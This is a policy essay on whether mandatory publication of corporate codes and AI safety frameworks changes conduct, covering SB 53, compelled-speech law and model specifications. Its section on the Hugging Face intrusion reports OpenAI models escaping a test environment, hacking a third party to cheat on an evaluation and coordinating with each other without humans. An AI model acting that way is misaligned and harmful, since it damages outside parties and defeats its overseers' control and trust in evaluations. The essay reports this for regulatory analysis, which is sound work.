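The first result depends on a small group of companies, which accounts for only 55 of the 1,282 annual observations, or about nine companies a year. When Arcot and Bruno compared these companies with others that departed from the code, the gap could have arisen by chance about one time in eight. This comparison matters most for explanations, because both groups departed from the code and only their reasons differed.

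Arcot and Bruno take the third result as a warning against pressing companies to comply. It might also arise because poor performance leads companies to change their governance. At Morrison, for example, shareholders demanded a conventional board after profits collapsed. Arcot and Bruno found that past performance did not predict a company's later governance score. They acknowledge, however, that companies might have changed their governance because they expected bad results, and they state that they are not inferring causality.

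Arcot and Bruno also tested whether investors read the explanations. If investors did, share prices should already have reflected the explanations, and buying the companies with the best ones should not have earned extra returns. But an investor who bought those companies and bet against the fully compliant ones would have earned an extra 1.33% a month, or about 17% a year. Arcot and Bruno conclude that investors looked at compliance and ignored explanations. The portfolio held so few companies that luck could account for a good part of that return, but the conclusion is consistent with how little British companies lost by giving bad explanations.

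*Governance Quality in a "Comply or Explain" Governance Disclosure Regime* (Luo and Salterio, 2014) is a similar study of Canada, where the code recommends 47 practices. It went further than Arcot and Bruno by giving a company two points for describing an alternative that served the same principle, one for following the recommendation and none for doing neither. Fewer than 7% of companies adopted all 47 practices, and about 45% adopted between 42 and 46. The recommendation that companies most often explained not following was to have an independent chair.

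Higher scores were strongly associated with higher firm value and weakly associated with higher return on shareholders' equity. Both associations weakened or disappeared when Luo and Salterio used the usual scoring, which treats any departure from a code as a failure. This pattern supports letting companies depart from a code. But firm value reflects investors' opinions, and the association was weak for return on equity, which is closer to a measure of what companies achieved.

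Departing from standard practice can also suit a company regardless of how well it explains the departure. Arcot and Bruno (2018), in *Corporate Governance and Ownership*, found that companies with a dominant shareholder did so more often and performed no worse. A shareholder who owns 40% of a company will monitor the managers whether or not the board has enough independent directors.

All these studies compare companies under the same duty to explain, so they can show that flexibility does little harm and that careful companies do well, but not that the duty made any company careful. Firms may instead choose an easier and less binding way to comply. The Institute for Gender and the Economy reports that under Canada's comply-or-explain rule on women in company leadership, 60% of companies wrote a diversity policy, but only 32% set a target that anyone could hold them to.

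### What SB 53 added in its first year

The AI laws cover too few developers, and have been in force for too short a time, for statistics of this kind to be possible. The remaining question is whether any developer did something in 2026 that it would not have done without SB 53. Having a framework is weak evidence of such a change, because most of the leading firms already had one before the law, just as most large companies already had ethics codes in 2003.

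The visible changes are mostly in documents. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second framework for regulators, and developers continued to leave most of their revisions unclear. Outsiders read the frameworks closely, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex became a legal accusation only because SB 53 had made OpenAI's promises binding. This partly supports the premise that someone will read what firms publish and act on it, but the accusation has not yet led to a ruling or to any reported change in a decision about a model.

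The best candidate for a change in conduct came in August, when OpenAI paused some internal work on a forthcoming model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the model had crossed a critical safety threshold because it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI described the new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research".

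A test result crossed a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance, and the company slowed down at its own expense, which is what a safety framework is supposed to achieve. But OpenAI had published thresholds of this sort before SB 53 existed, and the pause came a few weeks after its models had broken into another company's systems. Either the older framework or alarm over the break-in could explain the pause without the law.

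### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they exploited a security flaw and were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards with no human involved.

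SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state said that the incident at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Act's definitions suggest why. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

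The definitions are narrow because a state office that received every failed test would learn little from the reports. Still, a model breaking out of a test and attacking a third party's computers is a plausible early sign of the loss of control that the Act was written to prevent, and the reporting system did not cover such incidents. People outside OpenAI learned of the attack because the company chose to disclose it. Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

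OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked that the law "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for events such as a break-in or access to confidential information, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development.

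Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" by imposing costs that small rivals cannot afford. OpenAI had made much the same argument to Newsom a year earlier when opposing state rules. The objection is weaker while SB 53's heavier duties apply only to the largest developers, and Kimura accepted that the protections might be needed anyway. OpenAI was asking California to require particular precautions, which a publication mandate does not require.

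### An outside reader with inside access

The fullest example of a reader acting on a developer's safety claims concerns the risk reports that Anthropic publishes under its voluntary policy. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates AI research, with access to information that Anthropic had not made public. METR's criticism affected the report's text, and METR published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

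METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before taking over all of it.

The next report, published in August, ran to 186 pages. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled its pace.

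The report also contained bad news about Anthropic's own safeguards. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company "did not have to disclose" much of this information.

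In November METR, which had seen the evidence, reviewed the August report and found that it understated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a separate assessment that month, based on internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI. This estimate does not directly contradict Anthropic's August statement, because Anthropic was comparing its research with what people could have done without AI, while METR was comparing two periods.

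Five days after that assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations about future models, not on what it had observed so far. METR's criticism may have contributed to the statement. The approaching sale of shares may have contributed too, because it gave Anthropic's lawyers a reason to avoid understating a risk.

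METR could do this because Anthropic gave it access to internal data, which is much more useful than publication for checking claims like the August figure. SB 53 does not require developers to give outside reviewers such data. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Someone who read only the published report would have had little basis for disputing the figure.

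### Evidence for later rules

The Carnegie report defends SB 53 as a source of evidence for later laws, so its argument does not depend on developers having already become safer. It says lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. The report accepts that California still has to make sure the government hears about serious incidents and has no answer yet to AI that improves itself.

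Several of the people behind that defence have an interest in the law or in the companies it covers. The report's lead writer also worked on the 2025 study that shaped SB 53. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the state office that receives the incident reports. The report discloses these ties, and they do not make the argument wrong.

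A better test is where the important evidence of 2026 came from. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the news about Hugging Face, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the classifier gap and invited METR in. SB 53 required none of these disclosures, so the law deserves little credit for the information that most alarmed people. It may have produced more information in private, because developers must send the state summaries of their risk assessments for in-house model use, which the state does not publish.

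Critics think lawmakers gave up too much to get even that. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported, when Newsom signed the bill, that lobbying by the technology industry had led to the removal of safety and liability provisions. Those provisions would have acted on conduct directly, by requiring precautions or making developers pay for harm. The loss is greater if disclosure also persuades lawmakers that they have dealt with the problem, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider fear.

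California's lawmakers do not seem persuaded that publication changed how firms behave. In December Rob Bonta, the attorney general who enforces SB 53, and Senator Josh Becker proposed a bill to set "speed limits" for AI, as CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes them. The bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use to get AI to improve itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It targets the five fastest-moving developers. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent reviewers would verify monthly safety reports. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a package introduced on 7 December would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI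 and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems.

These proposals count against the prediction that a disclosure law would keep stronger measures off the agenda. They support the Carnegie report's theory less strongly, because lawmakers were responding to a year in which the most alarming facts came from sources other than the required disclosures. The proposals are still bills, and California has weakened or vetoed demanding AI bills before.

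Some of the evidence that SB 53 was meant to produce is not yet available. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summary can leave out the attack on Hugging Face because it did not count as a critical safety incident.

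## Whether the state may compel publication

In the United States, the First Amendment limits lawmakers' power to make firms publish more than they already do. It protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. A law that requires a firm to publish its code forces it to speak, so the firm can ask a court to block the law.

### Three tests for compelled speech

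The outcome depends heavily on which test the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- *Strict scrutiny* is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech, which is roughly speech connected to a sale. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must advance it directly without demanding more than necessary.
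- *Zauderer review* is the most lenient. It applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and the state mainly has to show that the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome.

The third test is named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost. The Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe litigation costs.

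If a state ordered Hollin to print the lead content of its valves on the box, a court would probably apply Zauderer. If it ordered Hollin to publish its opinion of import tariffs, a court would apply strict scrutiny. Hollin's ethics code falls somewhere between the two, because the code's contents are a matter of fact but also express the company's view of right and wrong.

Courts have become less willing to call a disclosure uncontroversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring crisis pregnancy centres to make disclosures about their services, because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The next year the Ninth Circuit still upheld a warning about mobile phone radiation. But courts later rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

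Sokhansanj and Arnold also report that courts have applied Zauderer to an SEC requirement that companies explain why they buy back their own shares. That is encouraging for comply-or-explain rules.

### California's social media law

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to post their terms of service. They also had to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether those terms defined certain categories of content, including hate speech, extremism, disinformation and harassment. In the report, they had to give any definitions, describe their policies on each category, and state how many posts they had flagged and acted on.

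X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued to block the law in September 2023. A district judge applied *Zauderer* and refused, reasoning that companies only had to identify policies they already had. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel reversed that decision as it applied to the reports on named categories.

California argued that a platform with no definition of hate speech could say so. The judges thought this made little difference, because even a decision not to define hate speech would reveal the company's position on a contentious subject. They also held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they weren't advertisements and companies had no economic reason to write them. A platform's existing terms might be commercial speech, but its "opinions about and reasons for those policies" were not.

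The state called the law a transparency measure about a product. The judges asked, "transparency into what?" They reasoned that if a disclosure were commercial merely because customers might care about it, a state could make a platform reveal its managers' political affiliations.

The judges therefore applied strict scrutiny, which California did not claim the law could survive. They suggested that the state could have required less, for example by making a company disclose whether it moderated a category of content but not how it defined that category. But they did not say that such a law would be valid.

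Their distinction between a policy and the reasons for it complicates SB 53's requirement that developers justify material changes to their frameworks. Under this reasoning, the state may find it easier to compel publication of the new text than of the justification. The rulings on share buybacks suggest otherwise, though they concerned a financial transaction.

### What survived the settlement

X did not appeal the ruling on the duty to post terms of service. The appeals court also did not decide whether California could require companies to send the state their terms, describe changes in detail, and explain how they enforce the terms.

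The two sides settled in February 2025. The state conceded that part of the law violated the First Amendment, according to Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025). The judgment, which the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes, declared unconstitutional the three subdivisions on definitions, policies and statistics for the named categories. Companies must still publish their terms and tell the state about changes twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *California social media law that drew X ire is partially dismissed*.

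The remaining law is close to the simplest publication mandate, requiring platforms to post their rules and report revisions. The provisions California lost would have let readers compare platforms on the same subjects. Goldman, in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, doubts that anyone will benefit from the surviving duties, "especially when the compliance teams water down their disclosures". He also thinks companies could still challenge those duties if the state tried to enforce them. No court upheld the duties on appeal, so the settlement is only weak evidence that they are constitutional.

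### The Florida and Texas laws

Other appeals courts had been more favourable to disclosure. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how social media platforms could moderate posts. Texas also required platforms to disclose how they moderated and promoted content, along with high-level statistics, while Florida required them to disclose their standards and any changes to their rules.

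The federal appeals courts for the two states applied Zauderer and upheld most of these duties, but the court in Florida's case rejected the duty to explain every removal because it found this too burdensome. The Ninth Circuit saw no conflict with its own decision, because neither state had required platforms to report on named controversial categories of content.

The Supreme Court set aside both rulings in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered or weighed the unconstitutional applications against the constitutional ones. The Court did not settle whether a state may require a platform to publish its general policies.

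*Moody* also makes it harder to strike down a whole law before anyone has applied it, so an AI developer might do better to challenge one of SB 53's ten topics than the entire Act. That rule did not protect AB 587's required reports on named categories, because every report raised the same constitutional problem.

### The challenge to California's training-data law

A pending case may show how these tests apply to AI developers. California's AB 2013 requires them to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, days before the first deadline.

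In March 2026 the district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. He was inclined to call them factual and uncontroversial, but thought the case was too different from misleading-advertising cases for Zauderer to apply, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He held that it was too early to tell whether the law required more than necessary.

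xAI also argued that the law destroyed its trade secrets and was too vague. These claims did not persuade Bernal either. He complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", in an order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he warned that xAI could still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" of its free-speech claim as the case developed.

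xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision on 18 November. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants the more lenient test. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, supports California on the free-speech claim. It argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

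Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts. That is possible, but the headline overstates the danger. The Ninth Circuit could rule narrowly on training data, and its decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. Two of the law's supporters also told Transformer they expected California to win.

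Even if the state won under intermediate scrutiny, developers could still sue over whether each required item was necessary. An injunction could suspend a duty for months while models kept improving.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could end the state AI laws without any court deciding the free-speech question, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. In 2025 senators voted 99–1 to remove a five-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A later attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill also failed.

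President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". It also threatened to restrict some federal grants to states with such laws, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). The order asked the Commerce Department to identify laws whose disclosure duties might violate the First Amendment, so it covers publication mandates.

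The administration's best-known court actions have concerned other kinds of law. In April 2026 it joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. According to PPC Land (2026), this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, so its case did not depend on compelled speech. Colorado had repealed the law by July (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the department backed xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

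Members of Congress have kept trying to override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but would regulate conduct directly by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If Congress instead passed its own publication mandate, that law would face the same First Amendment tests as state mandates do, because the amendment limits Congress as well as the states.

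### Publishing an existing safety framework

If a state orders developers to publish whatever safety framework they have, its best argument is that the framework already exists, the company chose every word, and the law names no subject on which the company must take a position. Such an order resembles the duty to post terms of service, which X did not challenge on appeal.

A developer could reply that terms of service are part of its deal with customers, while a framework records its judgements about weapons and loss of control. Customers seldom choose a chatbot because of those judgements, so the framework is harder to classify as commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit held that writing a belief into a policy does not by itself make the belief commercial speech.

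The state would probably win a challenge to a law requiring a company to publish its existing framework, since the framework describes how the company tests and releases a product it sells. But a developer could avoid that duty by not having a framework. SB 53 prevents this by requiring large developers to write one covering ten topics. This makes the law more useful but gives companies more compelled speech to object to.

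### Taking a position on named risks

A bolder law might list risks, such as biological attacks, mass unemployment and AI escaping human control, and require each developer to state its position on them. A developer could argue that this is AB 587 with different categories. It could also cite *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on the risk of exposing children to harmful content. The court wrote that the requirement "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State", as quoted by AEI. And if scientific disagreement about a weedkiller makes a warning about it controversial, disagreement about whether AI will escape human control surely makes a required statement on that risk controversial too.

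The state could answer that both of those laws concerned lawful speech by other people, whereas a recipe for a pathogen is dangerous regardless of anyone's politics. Preventing mass deaths is also a compelling interest, so this law is more likely than most to survive strict scrutiny. It would still have to be narrowly tailored, and a developer could argue that confidential reports to officials would protect the public just as well.

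Whether the state may compel an answer would depend largely on how it worded the question. It would be seeking facts about a product if it asked "Which tests for biological risk did you run, and what were the results?", but an opinion if it asked "How likely is your model to cause a catastrophe?" Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. SB 53 requires developers to publish facts, in transparency reports that summarise assessments they have carried out, but it also requires their frameworks to address "catastrophic risk" as the state defines it.

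### Explaining how a model treats political questions

The hardest duty to defend would require developers to publish how their models should answer contested political questions, such as those about abortion or immigration. A developer would argue that the state was forcing it to reveal its views on the kind of subject that troubled the court in X's case. Any answer would anger someone, so publication would press the company to change what its model says. xAI goes further in the Colorado case and argues that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026).

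The state's best reply is that people cannot judge a model's political answers well without knowing what its developer told it to do. The law would favour no particular answer and would require firms to publish only instructions that already exist. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it would probably fail in the Ninth Circuit, where California made much the same argument for AB 587 and lost.

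A state might do better with a law that requires developers to publish the whole model specification and does not mention politics. Such a law would resemble the general duties in Florida and Texas, though it would make the same political instructions public. The difference matters because a company with no political instructions would not have to announce and defend their absence.

A law is therefore more likely to survive a free-speech challenge if it lets the firm decide what its code says, but that freedom also allows firms to write vague codes. A requirement that promises be specific enough to check, like the one New York dropped, might avoid some of this conflict because the company would choose its own subjects and opinions. A company could still object that the state was making it rewrite its policy in the state's preferred style.

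### Compelled publication in the European Union

European law gives companies less protection against having to publish. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but lawmakers may place necessary and proportionate limits on both. EU law has no separate rule that makes compelled opinion presumptively invalid.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess risks, including those to elections and public debate, and to publish reports on what they find. A platform could challenge a particular demand as disproportionate or as exposing its trade secrets, but it would have a harder time arguing that the EU may not ask about such subjects at all.

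## Applying a publication mandate to model specifications

The free-speech rulings suggest that a state would do best to require developers to publish their whole model specification, without singling out a topic. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish theirs voluntarily, though most of their rivals publish much less.

### What developers publish now

OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In the GovAI policy brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) counts more than 30 principles in the Spec, such as "Don't be sycophantic", each with a detailed description, examples and exceptions. A "chain of command" ranks the instructions a model may receive from different people. OpenAI put the text in the public domain in February 2025. It promised in *Sharing the latest Model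 Spec* to keep new versions in a public repository, but it stopped writing a blog post for every update.

An early version of Anthropic's constitution, from 2022, had fewer than 350 words, according to *Living constitutions* (2026). A later version, which Chan quotes, told the model to prefer answers that promote "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" but did not explain what that meant. The January 2026 version has more than 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Anthropic put this version in the public domain.

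Few other developers have anything similar. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) looked for specifications from the leading developers and found only three usable documents. One came from OpenAI, one came from Anthropic, and the third was a list of rules that Google's researchers had written in 2022 for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot. It found no usable document from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

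Some developers publish their *system prompts*, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. Chan reports that, as of March 2026, xAI had published the prompts for its Grok 4 chatbot and Anthropic had published those for its apps, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published none. Users can therefore read a long statement of principles for ChatGPT but not its system prompts, while for Grok they can read the prompts but no such statement.

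### What SB 53 leaves out

SB 53 does not require a model specification, and the frameworks it requires cover only catastrophic risks, which do not include flattery. In the text AGORA reproduces, the transparency report must state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, but both concern what customers do with the model. A developer could write that its model is meant for drafting and coding and that nobody may use it to make weapons, without saying how the model should answer questions.

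The Act can still apply indirectly to part of a specification. If a developer's framework lists training models to refuse requests about biological weapons as a safeguard, the duty to comply with the framework covers that training. The Act's ban on false statements could also apply to what a specification says about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The Act would not normally cover rules about honesty, political questions or flattery.

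New York and Illinois adopted California's ten topics, so their frameworks have the same gap. The AI bills that California lawmakers proposed in December 2026 are mainly about self-improving AI and shutdown plans.

### The EU's private specification

The EU's code of practice comes closest to a mandate. Before a signatory puts one of its most capable models on the market, it must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. The text on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website requires this report to specify how the company intends the model to operate, including:

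- the principles it should follow
- how it should rank different principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions
- the system prompt

The code does not specify how detailed the answers must be. Chan argues that the AI Office needs the specification to judge whether a company's safeguards match its model's risks, so the company must include every detail that could significantly affect those risks. For example, "do not help anyone obtain a biological weapon" is too vague, because it leaves open whether the model may share general facts about such weapons. A company does not need to resolve every conflict between principles, since 30 principles form hundreds of pairs, but it should explain which takes priority when honesty conflicts with withholding dangerous information. Chan also thinks a company must supply the system prompt for each of its own products that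 uses the model. This is one researcher's interpretation, but it fits the purpose of the report well.

The public may see little of this. Signatories must publish a summary of the report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the code's description of the summary includes risk assessments and safeguards but not intended behaviour. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim one. The interim report does not have to include the specification, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before officials receive it.

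Signatories must update the report when something materially undermines their argument that the model's risks are acceptable. A new instruction to recommend the company's own products would hardly do that. Regular updates are also due every six months for a company's most capable models. The AI Office might see the instruction in the system prompt at the next one, but customers would have no right to see it.

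### A liability shield in return for publication

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the U.S. Congress. (It is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act.) The bill would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors their products make when doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer must publish a specification and a *model card*, a technical description of the model's training, tests and limits, and must tell professionals about the product's known failures.

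The bill defines a specification more broadly than the EU code does, to include the system prompt, any constitution used in training, and the instructions given to the people who rate a model's answers. Those ratings shape what the model learns, so the instructions can reveal more about a company's real aims than a public statement of principles does. A developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing.

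The developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure. Suppose it learns on 1 March that its AI legal assistant invents court rulings, and has not updated its documents by 15 April, when a lawyer's client loses a case over an invented ruling. The developer loses its immunity if the missing update caused the loss, but keeps it otherwise.

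Because the bargain is voluntary, it avoids most of the free-speech problem. It is also generous to developers, since immunity under the bill does not depend on whether the model follows its specification. A company could publish honest rules, see its model break them, and keep its immunity as long as it updated the documents and was not reckless. Injured clients could still sue the professional. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

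### Buying AI for the federal government

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump issued in July, governs the language models that federal agencies buy. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order directed officials to let vendors make such judgements visible by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents.

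This resembles a comply-or-explain rule. The government sets a standard of neutrality, and a developer that departs from it can still sell its model if it tells users about the slant.

The guidance that followed weakened the part about specifications. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), does not mention them in its list of what agencies must request from every vendor: a policy on acceptable use, a model card or similar document, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about system prompts, but the vendor sends them to the agency and does not have to publish them. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

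Federal contracts provide a penalty that a voluntary specification lacks. Agencies are told to make these requirements a condition of payment, and if a vendor refuses to fix a violation, they can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. But Hickok (2026) objects that vendors may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

### Proposals for a public duty

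In October 2024 Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that developers publish their model specifications. They had disagreed about SB 1047, the bill Newsom had just vetoed. Their proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), gives three reasons. Users could tell whether a model's behaviour was intended, and researchers could collect and study the unintended cases. Outsiders could find mistakes in the text, much as programmers find bugs in published code. Most importantly, people deserve to know the goals and principles of systems that may come to run much of the economy and government.

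Ball and Kokotajlo left open whether the expectation should come from a law, an industry standard or voluntary promises. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan later argued that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. That approach would suit a specification, because one document often covers all of a company's models.

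### Waivers and revisions for an AI model

A developer can exempt its model from a published specification without the kind of waiver request an officer might make, either by giving the model an undisclosed instruction or by making a special version for one customer. Anthropic discloses something like the second in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which states that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit this constitution". The sentence does not identify the models or the principles they depart from.

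A specification may also let business customers change how the model behaves, for example by limiting it to questions about their products. A customer who does so is still following the specification, so a duty to report waivers would not cover the change, just as it does not cover a deal under Hollin's approval clause. This gap does no harm when a bank tells its chatbot to discuss only banking, but it may if the specification lets customers make the model hide facts from users.

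Revising a model specification is also more complicated. Hollin's officers can follow a new rule on the day the board adopts it, but a model may need further training before it follows a new text. The developer can also retrain the model without changing the text. According to *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's models and Model Spec change on separate schedules, and outsiders do not know which version of the spec OpenAI used to train a given model.

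Anthropic's new constitution shows how much a company's published specification can differ from the one it uses in training. Late in 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values. Willison reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic quickly confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Anthropic published the constitution the following January. Until then, customers were using a model trained on a text they could not officially read. The last full constitution Anthropic had published dated from 2023, so a list of changes to the public text would not have revealed the difference.

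### Two kinds of breach

Suppose Hollin promises in its catalogue that its valves will hold a certain pressure. The sales director might tell the foundry to use a cheaper alloy that she knows will fail sooner. Or the foundry might use the right alloy and still produce a bad batch. Customers get leaking valves either way, but only the sales director's instruction is comparable to breaking an ethics code.

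A developer can break a specification in the same two ways. One is to publish a rule that its model treats all companies' products fairly while training the model to favour the developer's own. Somebody chose to do that knowing what the rule required, and could have disclosed an exception or changed the text. The published rule also helped to mislead people. The same is true of an officer who secretly buys from a relative, so a law modelled on ethics codes suits this kind of breach.

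A developer may also sincerely train its model to be fair and find that it favours some companies anyway. Training rewards some patterns of behaviour and discourages others, but nobody can fully predict what a model will learn from it. In this case nobody has decided to depart from the specification, so there is no waiver to report. The useful duties here are to test, warn and repair, as we require of makers of faulty products.

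It is also impractical to treat every departure from a specification as a violation, because models answer so many questions. If a model answered a billion questions a day and departed from its specification once in 10,000 answers, there would be 100,000 violations a day. At SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, the developer would owe $100 billion a day. Any developer facing such penalties would withdraw its specification or remove its substantive commitments.

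Some cases fall between the two. Chan cites an antisemitism incident involving Grok 4 as an example of an unauthorised change to a system prompt. An employee makes such a change deliberately, but the company may not know about it. A developer that rewards answers users like, knowing that users tend to like flattery, takes a foreseeable risk of flattery without aiming for it. When a developer learns of a fault and leaves it alone for months, its inaction becomes a choice, as it does under the SEC's clause on implicit waivers.

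When a model breaches its published specification, outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer ordered the breach or failed to prevent it. A biased answer, for example, looks the same in both cases. To find out, someone has to see the training instructions or hear from an employee who has seen them. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* separates evidence of how a model behaves from evidence of the process its developer followed, and finds significant gaps in both.

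### A short draft mandate

A law for model specifications could apply to the same large developers as SB 53 and contain six rules:

1. The developer publishes a specification for each model it offers. This includes any written guidance it uses to train the model or grade its answers, and the system prompts of its own products.
2. It may not knowingly train or instruct a model to act against the specification, unless it publishes an exception.
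3. It publishes each exception within four business days, stating which rule it relaxes, for which product or type of customer, and who approved it.
4. It lists every material change to the specification within four business days, with the old and new wording, and states which models it has trained on which version.
5. When it learns that a model often departs from the specification, it announces this within 15 days, along with what it plans to do. If it then leaves the fault alone for an unreasonable time, it has made an exception under rule 3.
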